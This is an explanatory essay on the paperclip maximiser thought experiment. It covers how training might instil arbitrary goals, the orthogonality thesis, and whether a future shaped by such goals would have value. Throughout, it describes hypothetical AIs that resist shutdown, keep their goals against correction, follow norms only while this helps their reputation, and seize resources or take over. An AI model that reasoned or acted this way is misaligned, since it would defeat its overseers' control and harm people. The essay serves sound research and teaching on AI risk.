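# Paperclip maximisers and other narrow AI goals: whether training would produce them and whether their fulfilment has moral value

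## The paperclip maximiser and the two questions it raises

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. In the usual story, the AI is far more capable than people and turns the Earth, and later whatever else it can reach, into paperclips and paperclip factories. The example dates from 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom both used it. It has become the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity without malice.

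Much of the argument about the paperclip maximiser concerns two questions. The first is whether the methods that companies now use to build AI could produce a system with this goal or a similar one, such as maximising profit. The second is whether a future controlled by such a system would be worth anything.

### Goals and maximising

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Most people want money for what it helps them get, and an AI might want energy, computers or to stay switched on for the same reason. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018): "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A machine whose only final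 goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody told it to value its own survival.

To maximise something is always to take the action that one expects to lead to the most of it. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of such ideas, gives an exact definition. The agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way the world could go, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. For a paperclip maximiser the number grows in proportion to how many paperclips exist and how long each one lasts:

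$$U = k\sum_i t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of seconds that paperclip $i$ lasts over the lifetime of the universe, and $k$ is any positive constant. Only paperclips appear in the sum, so nothing else can outweigh them. The agent never has enough, since the trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first. It only has to prefer, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one from which it expects more paperclips, so it does not need perfect foresight. Yudkowsky reduces the design to two factual questions: how many paperclips would result from this policy, and which policy would result in a very large number? A system that repeatedly answers the second question and acts on the answer is a paperclip maximiser, and it needs no view about what is right.

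Much of a paperclip maximiser's behaviour follows from its definition alone. It would seek matter and energy, do whatever science helps it use them efficiently, and build the technology to reach other galaxies. It would also keep its goal, for a reason Bostrom (2003) gives in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An agent with top goal X judges every option by how well it serves X, including the option of changing itself into an agent that wants Y instead, so the change will generally look like a mistake. Bostrom offered this as a reassurance that an AI which starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being so, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser will not deliberately give up its goal.

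### How a modern model gets its goals

A modern language model is a network with a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts. Developers do not write a utility function of this kind into it.

The first stage is pretraining. The model predicts each next word fragment in an enormous body of mostly human text, and a program adjusts the model's settings slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. To get good at this, a model has to learn a lot about the world and the people who wrote the text. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing software, and receives a score, called the reward, from human raters, another model or an automatic check. The training program then adjusts the settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat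 humanity*, describes the process as trial and error and points out that the people in charge of it will often be misinformed or confused.

Both stages shape the model's behaviour, and neither includes a step where someone enters what the model should want. It therefore helps to distinguish specified goals from learned goals. A specified goal is one that people state for a system, as an objective, a reward rule or an instruction. A learned goal is one the system acquires through training, whether or not anyone stated it.

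In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares show how these can differ by imagining an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI paints the barn, so it passes the only test that the training applied. But it might do so because it has come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, or bright colours, or approving looks from the owner. Most likely, they think, it has a whole collection of such preferences. These all lead to the same behaviour on the barn, but they could lead to very different things in other surroundings or in a much more capable AI. The example isn't evidence of how often training goes this way, but it does show why we can't tell from good behaviour in training which goal an AI has learned.

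### Two versions of one example

The idea that an AI could pursue a harmless goal by ruinous means predates the paperclip example. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers.

The paperclips first appear in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list about radical future technology, with the subject line "who cares if humanity is doomed". When Harris asked him in 2018 whether the example came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew it was his own, but that it might still be Bostrom's. He recalled that it was prompted by someone asking what right people have to constrain minds smarter than their own, given that such minds will surely create something very worthwhile.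 Yudkowsky had a lot of sympathy with this feeling, but thought it rested on a factual error about what happens when one takes a random AI and makes it much bigger. He told Harris he worried that the AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be at a "tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip".

In a longer version of the story, Yudkowsky describes how an AI could come to pursue the molecular shape. Researchers try to teach an AI something sensible, perhaps to obey human orders safely, and the training seems to work. At some point the AI understands people well enough to predict which behaviour will earn reward. From the outside this looks exactly like success, so the researchers scale the system up. By then, the AI is pursuing a goal that grew out of some internal criterion once related to the reward signal. Some arrangement of atoms satisfies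 that criterion better, per unit of matter, than any other, so an AI that maximises will make as many copies of it as it can. The arrangement might happen to be very small and bent like a paperclip, even though nobody in the story ever mentions paperclips to the AI.

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making paperclips. This could happen, for example, if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The familiar factory version came later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips.

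The factory AI follows its instructions exactly, but they leave out everything else that people care about, so this is a failure of the specified goal. In Yudkowsky's laboratory, the instructions may have been excellent. The failure there is in the learned goal, because the AI follows some other goal that training happened to produce. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for alignment researchers, uses the field's terms for these, "outer" and "inner" alignment failure. The wiki's editors renamed the entry after the molecular squiggles because so many readers had taken the paperclips to be an instruction.

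The two failures need different remedies. In the factory case, better wording might prevent the failure, and so might an AI that works out what its owners really meant, which Bostrom had already suggested in 2003. Neither helps if the AI acquires a different goal from the one stated.

Popular accounts nearly always repeat the factory version, or something close to it. Bostrom did so in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), where the trouble begins when somebody gives an AI an explicit goal. He told the magazine, "It doesn't have to be paper clips. It could be anything." *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the site of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes a machine with a harmless goal and "bad programming". Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also introduces the example as one about poorly specified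 AI in *Let's make paperclips!*

Yudkowsky regards all this as a distortion. He told Harris that the first AI with general intelligence will come out of a research laboratory, not a paperclip factory, and that the people there are not foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips, make money or end all war. His first message is less clear on this point than his later accounts. The lines people usually quote from it describe an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" and do not mention molecules or training. His complaint also does not remove every worry about specified goals, because a specification can be bad without being foolish. The Alignment Forum entry gives the example of an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer, which it could achieve by vaporising everybody. Bostrom's paper warns of a subtler case, in which an AI builds a world that people would now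 call desirable but irreversibly loses things essential to human flourishing.

### What the example was for

In either version, the paperclips were meant to illustrate two points. The first is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The second is that an AI could destroy people without hating them. In his best-known sentence on the subject, Yudkowsky wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

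According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips were a deliberately dull example, chosen because nobody was likely to build a machine to maximise them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they carry no emotional load. Yudkowsky also uses "paperclip" to mean anything that would be "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", that is, even to somebody who tries hard to appreciate strange forms of value and accepts that there may be good things people do not yet understand. Some writers use the example more broadly. A comment in the Arbital entry explains that "your AI will become a paperclip maximizer" often means only that the AI will pursue some goal not very close to human preferences, with results just as worthless to people. This is a much larger claim than the original, since it covers goals that are neither simple nor silly.

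### Two questions

The debate that gave rise to the example, about whether smarter minds would create something worthwhile, continues. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, gave the clearest short statement of the question in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them is aligned, even if the user prefers oranges. An unaligned AI pursues goals other than doing what people want.

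Christiano wrote that many people feel humanity should be happy for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. These people accept that an AI could in principle want only paperclips, and that handing it the universe would be a problem, but they find it unrealistic that an AI would have such uninteresting preferences. Christiano disagreed. He suspected that they were thinking of AIs as children, who grow up, spread through the universe and make their own strange kind of art. He argued that it would be just as accurate to think of AIs as companies, and just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its own strange kind of profit.

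The physicist David Deutsch is an optimist of this sort. As Harris reports in the MIRI transcript, Deutsch expects AIs to be like future generations, whose values may differ from their parents' but will be continuous with them. Yudkowsky replied that what a given kind of system does when switched on is an empirical matter, which no definition of intelligence or descent can settle. The same point applies to Christiano's comparison of companies with children, which gives a reason to doubt that AIs will turn out like children but does not show that they will turn out like PepsiCo.

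Christiano and the optimists he discusses agree that a universe of paperclips would be a bad outcome, but disagree about whether anything like it would happen. Others dispute that it would be bad. Arun, for example, suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". These disagreements raise a question about realism, which is what goals AI systems would in fact acquire, and a question about moral value, which is what the pursuit and fulfilment of those goals would be worth. People often mistake arguments about one for arguments about the other. But a proof that a paperclip universe is worthless would give no reason to expect one, and finding the factory story absurd does not show that the goals AIs do acquire will be any better.

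The two questions are independent. Yudkowsky holds that training could well produce pointless goals and that their fulfilment would be worth nothing, which makes losing control of AI about as bad as anything could be. Christiano's optimists agree that fulfilling such goals would be worth nothing, but reject the prediction that training could well produce them. Somebody else might accept the prediction but deny that the result would be worthless, because the AIs could be conscious and take real satisfaction in making paperclips. A fourth person might think that AIs which learned from human writing will have recognisably human interests, and also that a civilisation of contented paperclip makers would have been worth something.

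Whether fulfilling an AI's goal has moral value can also depend on the goal. Christiano thinks the automated PepsiCo is realistic and would not welcome it, but he believes that some other unaligned AIs might be good successors to humanity.

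## Narrow goals, uninteresting goals and uniform outcomes

The paperclip maximiser has several properties. It wants only one thing, that thing is simple, and no amount of it is ever enough. It cares about how many paperclips the universe ends up containing and not at all about how it behaves along the way, and the result seems worthless to nearly everyone. The wiki entry on the paperclip maximiser at LessWrong, an online forum, does not separate these properties: the AI has "one simple goal", it maximises it, and it values something that humans "would consider almost worthless". But an AI could have any of these properties without the others, and the world it would produce depends a lot on which ones it has.

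A goal is narrow if it has few components, such as a single quantity that the agent tries to increase. It is uninteresting if its fulfilment seems worthless in itself to people who consider it, however complicated it is. An outcome is uniform if nearly all resources go into one kind of thing, and barren if it contains almost nothing of value. Here is how five possible goals compare:

| Goal | Number of wants | Complexity of each | Appetite | What it concerns | Worth of the result |
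|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | One | Very low | Unlimited by definition | Outcomes, however distant | None, by stipulation |
| Company profit | One | One number, with elaborate accounting behind it | Usually unlimited | Outcomes, within any rules the company respects | Little in the money itself |
| A high training score | One | Low | Depends on whether the score has a maximum | Usually a near event | None in the score itself |
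| One kind of music | One | High | Could be either | Outcomes | Open to dispute |
| A thousand unrelated alien wants | A thousand | Varies | Depends on each want | Could include the agent's own conduct | Possibly none |

Some of these entries depend on details that a short name for the goal leaves out. For example, people would describe both of the following AIs as wanting a high score. One wants only full marks on its present task, which it can get, and then it has nothing more to seek. The other wants the largest possible total over all future tasks, so it can always get more and has a reason to stop anyone from ending the tasks.

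The number of wants an agent has also depends on how we count them. In a parable from Nate Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an engineer predicts that an AI will not be monomaniacal, and is asked in reply whether people aren't monomaniacal from the perspective of an AI that wants squiggles. To such an AI, art, friendship and cooking might all look like one odd human obsession. We can also add any set of wants together into a single utility function, so counting them only makes sense once we have settled what the components are.

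### How many wants can produce a uniform world

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and three wants, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. A unit of resources buys the same amount of each. If value rises in proportion to quantity, the agent maximises

$$U = 5x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the units it spends on each want. A unit spent on the first want always adds 5, whether it is the first unit or the hundredth, and a unit spent elsewhere adds only 3 or 2. All 100 units therefore go to the first want, for a total of 500. A split of 50, 30 and 20 would give only 380. The agent really does have three wants, but two of them leave no trace in the world.

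When value is proportional, an agent puts all its resources into whichever want gives the most value per unit of resources. If the third want needed only a quarter as many resources as before, each unit would produce 8 points' worth of it, and it would get all 100 units. This is why the AI in Yudkowsky's story makes only one molecular shape. Even an agent with a thousand alien wants of this kind fulfils only one of them, unless there is an exact tie.

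Now let value rise with the logarithm of quantity, so that each doubling adds the same amount:

$$U = 5\ln x_1 + 3\ln x_2 + 2\ln x_3$$

One more unit for the first want now adds about $5/x_1$, which shrinks as $x_1$ grows. The agent shifts resources until one more unit would add the same amount for every want, so that $5/x_1 = 3/x_2 = 2/x_3$, which happens at 50, 30 and 20. With logarithms, each want's share of the resources equals its share of the total weight, regardless of how resource-intensive the want is or how many resources the agent has. A want with a thousandth of the weight gets a thousandth of the resources, which would be a large amount if the agent had a galaxy's resources.

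*All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls an agent concave if it values extra resources less the more it already has. Concave agents generally divide resources among their wants so that the last unit spent on each adds the same value, though with some value curves a minor want still gets nothing. If each extra unit spent on any want adds more value than the one before, the agent puts everything into a single want.

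Finally, suppose that 10 units fully satisfy each want. The agent uses 30 units, and its wants give it no reason to use the other 70. Whenever the budget is larger than the total needed to satisfy every want, the difference is left over, and it grows as the budget grows.

### Appetites that end

An AI with modest wants might leave most of the universe alone, but only if every want has a limit. If we add a fourth want, worth only 0.001 per unit but without any limit, the AI spends all 70 spare units on it. With a budget of a million units, it spends 999,970 of them, or 99.997% of the world, on the want it cares about least.

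Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument without the numbers in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page that accompanies their book. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen at home, because the need for air is easily met. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so a person who has both wants is insatiable overall. They add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is open-ended. If so, a messy set of wants is more dangerous than a narrow goal in this respect.

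More encouragingly, the same sum implies that the agent fills its limited wants before it puts any resources into the faint one, because a unit of resources is worth at least 2 when used for a limited want and only 0.001 when used for the faint one. If one of the limited wants were that people keep the Earth, the agent would set the Earth aside and use the rest.

This assumes that an AI's wants add up. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to distort one another instead. People who want to preserve nature might also want to change the parts where larvae eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might want to change them first. An AI can give a want its full share of resources and still produce something that we wouldn't recognise as fulfilling it.

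An agent may keep going even when its goal has an obvious stopping point. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his case of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten. Say the goal is worth 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and the AI is 99.9% sure that they do. A better camera that raises this to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to the goal's expected value. That gain is tiny, but the AI has no other goal, so it builds the camera and then a better one. Although the goal's value is capped at 1, there is no limit to the resources the AI will use on it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants one particular car to be red, which could build defences around the car so that nobody ever paints it blue.

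This argument depends on the AI being an exact maximiser that doesn't mind effort. A slight dislike of using energy would end the recounting, and so would a rule of stopping at 99.9%. In the discussion under the post, one reader appealed to the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The post lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil as features that make huge investments less attractive to an AI. So to tell whether an AI has a limited appetite, we need to know what it wants, how it handles uncertainty, how far ahead it looks and whether it maximises at all.

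Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works through a case in which the AI always wants paperclips and only the shape of the appetite changes. The AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep the peace. Now suppose its utility is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

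where $w$ is its wealth in dollars. This can never exceed 1, and $500 already brings it to about 0.993. Suppose the AI also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promised payment. An offer of about $394 is then enough, because 51% of $u(394)$ comes to slightly more than 0.5, which is the most that a rebellion with even odds can be worth. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future payments at 10% a year, this is about 10 cents a day.

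Forethought proposes that developers try to train this kind of preference into AIs, and doesn't assume that AIs already have it. The arrangement also fails if an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. But it does show that we can predict little about what an AI would do just from knowing that it wants paperclips, since one such AI might demand half the universe while another would accept a small payment.

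### Wants about conduct

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it evaluates the agent by outcomes, and deontological if it evaluates the agent's actions directly. Training an AI to imitate what people do uses a deontological objective. Curing cancer by whatever method works is a consequentialist objective, and it is attractive because the developer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one.

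In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) imagines a sect of humans who are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, and who mainly want to spend their own money on paperclips. They fill their backyards with boxes of paperclips, and the richer members own warehouses of them. They want what a paperclip maximiser wants, and may never feel that they have enough. But they also care about how they treat others, so their neighbours are as safe as anyone else's.

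Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two worries about paperclip maximisers: that they will kill people, steal and overthrow governments, and that they will gain enough power to steer civilisation, in line with their values, towards a future of roughly zero value. The sect raises only the second worry, and only if its members come to control most of what there is. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear what grounds ordinary liberal norms provide for objecting to that.

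Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that a very capable AI could have wants like these. He thinks an AI can care enough about outcomes to invent technology and improve itself while also having stable preferences about following norms, citing humans as the example. But he also points out that an AI that cares only about the distant future can follow norms whenever a good reputation is useful and break them whenever it can get away with it. Other things being equal, the distant future will then look more like what that AI wants than what a more scrupulous AI wants.

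*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers an agent that is averse to seeking power, and so might avoid it even while maximising expected utility. But the paper doubts that this possibility changes the general argument for expecting AIs to seek power when we know nothing about what an agent wants, since the agent might just as well enjoy power for its own sake. Preferences about how to act are a reason for optimism only if there is some reason to think that training produces the right ones.

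### What happens to the features a goal leaves out

In the allocation example, we considered what an agent with a few wants would do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things that people value but the agent's goal omits.

In their model, $L$ features describe the world, and a human always prefers more of each. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources, and no feature can fall below its minimum. The human gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the features and always rewards more of those. The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as close as possible to the highest the goal allows.

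If this process settles, every feature omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and spend the freed resources on a feature that its goal mentions. That would raise its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

This first result does not prove that the human is worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising income, how meaningfully people engage, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. The human's utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The robot's goal includes only income and engagement.

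Suppose the service starts with 3 units each of income and engagement and about 6.4 units each of variety and well-being, for a total of 18.8. As the robot shifts resources, the total at first rises to 20, the best possible, with 5 units of everything. Anyone who watched only this stage would conclude that the goal was a good one. The robot carries on because its own score is still rising. If no feature can fall below zero, it finishes with about 7.1 units each of income and engagement and no variety or well-being. Its score has then risen from 6 to 14.1, and the human's total has dropped to 14.1.

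The main theorem gives the conditions under which the losses have no limit. For any level of utility $u$, however low, the robot will eventually push the human's utility below $u$ if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of the kind in the model if and only if, for every $u$, the set of states that are both physically possible and at least as good as $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that any change, taken far enough, makes the world either impossible or very bad.

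Diminishing returns are the usual reason why the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the human's sensitivity to a feature as the utility gained per unit of resources put into it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, $U$ is the human's utility and $C$ measures resource use. If sensitivity falls towards zero as a feature grows, each further gain in income matters less to the human, while the variety and well-being given up for it matter as much as ever. Under some technical conditions, this is enough for the theorem to apply.

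None of this requires a narrow goal. A goal that includes 999 out of a thousand valued features is still incomplete, and the theorem still applies if the missing one can fall far enough. Giving the included features logarithmic value doesn't help either. In the allocation example, logarithmic value protected the weaker wants only because the agent had them. A feature that the agent doesn't value has a weight of zero and so gets nothing. However, the theorem doesn't cover a goal whose reward stops increasing at some point, because the model assumes that more is always better for the robot.

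Several other assumptions may not hold for a real system:

- In the model, lowering an omitted feature always frees resources. In practice, a factory that ruins its workers' health may produce less, at least until it can replace the workers.
- The robot optimises without end and reaches the limit. Real systems may be too weak for that, and we have seen that the early stages can be beneficial.
- Some omitted features may have a floor that isn't so bad, as in the example where the total stops falling at 14.1.
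- The human never changes the goal or switches the robot off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens without the last assumption. If the robot could move in any way that raises its score, the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once, since it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which doesn't destroy resources needlessly. The human can then give it the features that currently matter most, let it run briefly, and choose again. As long as the robot moves slowly enough between these updates, every step is an improvement until the most important features all matter equally. It also helps if the robot leaves the omitted features unchanged, because any rise in its score is then a real gain for the human. They acknowledge that both remedies are hard to achieve, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a long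 list of things that nobody has written down and must not interfere with people's ability to change its goal.

The theorem is about a goal people specify. The same mathematics applies to a goal an AI has learned, if the AI pursues it as relentlessly as the robot does. Whether trained AIs do that is an empirical question.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, and their argument covers both goals that developers write down and goals that come from human feedback. They compare a robot with an untrained policy, which will probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function and so rearranges the world into whatever scores highest. They then prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to much worse results than the untrained robot's,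 unless people supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and even produces good results. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all possible outcomes have a value close to zero, which people who expect strange worlds to be worth something will not accept.

### Complicated goals and worthless results

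Arbital's *Random utility function* makes a similar assumption about goals drawn at random. In its model, each possible goal is a computer program that assigns a number to every outcome, and the probability of drawing it is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for that goal. Each extra bit halves the probability, so simple goals are the most likely, though one can adjust the probabilities to give complicated goals a better chance. The entry proposes that the best attainable world for a randomly drawn goal is almost always "the moral equivalent of paperclips". Even a pattern that takes a million bits to specify could contain nothing that anyone cares about.

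This is a claim about value, which the lottery alone doesn't prove. The entry also states that a random utility function is not drawn from those of agents that actually exist, so the lottery doesn't show which goals training would produce.

Complexity could still matter. In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Slimepriestess objects that paperclips are a kind of "anti-art", and compares an AI that maximises music with one that maximises the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. She thinks people could find beauty in a great deal of alien music they didn't understand, just as someone who would never collect stamps can admire a stamp collection. Both AIs have narrow goals and might fill the universe with one kind of thing, but if she is right about the music, only the DMV maximiser's universe would be barren.

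A narrow goal therefore does not always lead to a barren outcome. The music might be worth having, and Carlsmith's sect and the AI that settles for 10 cents a day would leave most of the world to other people, even though all they want is paperclips. An agent with a thousand intricate wants can also produce a barren outcome. If it values the object of each want in proportion to quantity, without limit, it will turn everything into whichever one takes the fewest resources to produce. To predict what an AI would do to the world, we need to know both what it wants and how much it values getting more as it accumulates it.

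## The argument that training could leave an AI with an arbitrary goal

Hardly anyone would ask an AI to fill the universe with paperclips. People who think an AI might come to want something similar therefore need to explain how training could produce such a goal by accident. The usual explanation draws mostly on Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and it has four premises:

1. Almost any final goal can go with high intelligence.
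2. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals produce the same behaviour.
3. The goals that result will be strange.
4. More capable systems will turn strange drives into the determined pursuit of particular outcomes.

### High intelligence and pointless goals

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible agents at almost every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, skills that are as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing malaria. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

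Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way without the payment, so such an agent is possible. Yudkowsky calls this the weak form of the thesis. The strong form, which Yudkowsky also accepts, adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient. For example, it would not need a mental defect that hid the pointlessness of paperclips from it. Such a defect would limit its intelligence and make it a worse planner than a superintelligence that made paperclips for the aliens' money.

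Bostrom and Yudkowsky both present the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky says that it concerns the space of possible designs, not what a researcher would want to build. *The Obliqueness Thesis* points out that even if any combination of goal and intelligence "could in principle" exist, some may be far more likely than others. For example, Ernest Vincent Wright wrote a whole novel without the letter e, so such novels are possible, but a novel picked at random is very unlikely to be one.

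People often miss this distinction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the confusion may be partly due to how the questions were worded. The post also lists ways in which intelligence and goals could be closely related even if the thesis is true. For example, nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

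Bostrom's paper makes one claim about likelihood, that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal in code, but much less clearly true of a modern language model, because nobody writes its goal and it learns from human text.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that developers can already use reinforcement learning to make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, even one as trivial as a video game score. If the reward determines the goal, then goals and skill vary independently in practice as well as in principle. But Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only a few kinds of reward could, high ability would restrict an AI's goals.

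### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

A common objection is that an AI far wiser than people would notice that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, extend this objection to the whole case that AI threatens humanity's existence. They think the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

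Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an enormously improved Go program. In the usual story, the program realises that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it should kill everyone to improve its chances, yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can think of bribery couldn't also question its goal. People often do this, as when an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

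Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal. But he argues that a paperclip maximiser would nearly always keep its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. It would judge any alternative goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips that goal would lead to. It could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer paperclips", it would reject that thought as false, just as it would reject the thought that the moon is made of green cheese.

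Häggström describes one way to make a paperclip maximiser change its goal. A stronger AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal. The paperclip maximiser would give up its goal if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them had to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. He also points out that it might not save us. If the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence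 might replace people with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than they do.

Dung argues that an AI that knows what is right won't necessarily do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging that you ought to do something necessarily gives you a motive or reason to do it. But internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of an AI that writes brilliant ethics papers and turns people into paperclips. So internalism gives little reason to expect a capable AI to act morally unless an AI needs genuine moral judgement to be capable, and Dung argues that it doesn't.

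*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) argues that an AI would have to learn what its goal is, because no programmer could fully specify even "maximise paperclips" in advance. The programmer would have to decide, for example, whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if no paper is left for it to hold. Learning a goal seems to require a standard for judging candidate goals, and any such standard looks like the AI's real goal. Petersen's solution is for the AI to adjust its beliefs and tentative goals until they cohere, treating none of them as beyond revision.

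Petersen then notes that software can be copied and split, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and another agent that carries on its project. He argues that there is also no sharp line between the AI and the people whose project it inherited. As the AI works out what it wants, it will therefore consider what those people wanted, which was useful paperclips, and eventually what everyone wants. Petersen thinks this is close to ethical reasoning, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

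The weak step in Petersen's argument is from an AI knowing what its makers wanted to the AI wanting it too. People have learned that natural selection favoured leaving many descendants, but few take this as a reason to change their own aims. Petersen also makes an exception for goals that are precise enough to need no learning, such as an exact alloy, shape and range of sizes. With a goal like that, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". The tiny molecular shape in Yudkowsky's story is such a goal, so Petersen's argument would not apply to it even if every step were sound.

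AIs might also converge on a goal other than human morality or paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that competition would favour AIs that value intelligence itself.

### Counting the goals that fit

Training can reward only behaviour that looks good to developers, not the motives behind it, as Todd points out in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*. Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, developers would surely try to give it a good one, but training would reward the right behaviour whatever goal led to it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imagined barn-painting AI.

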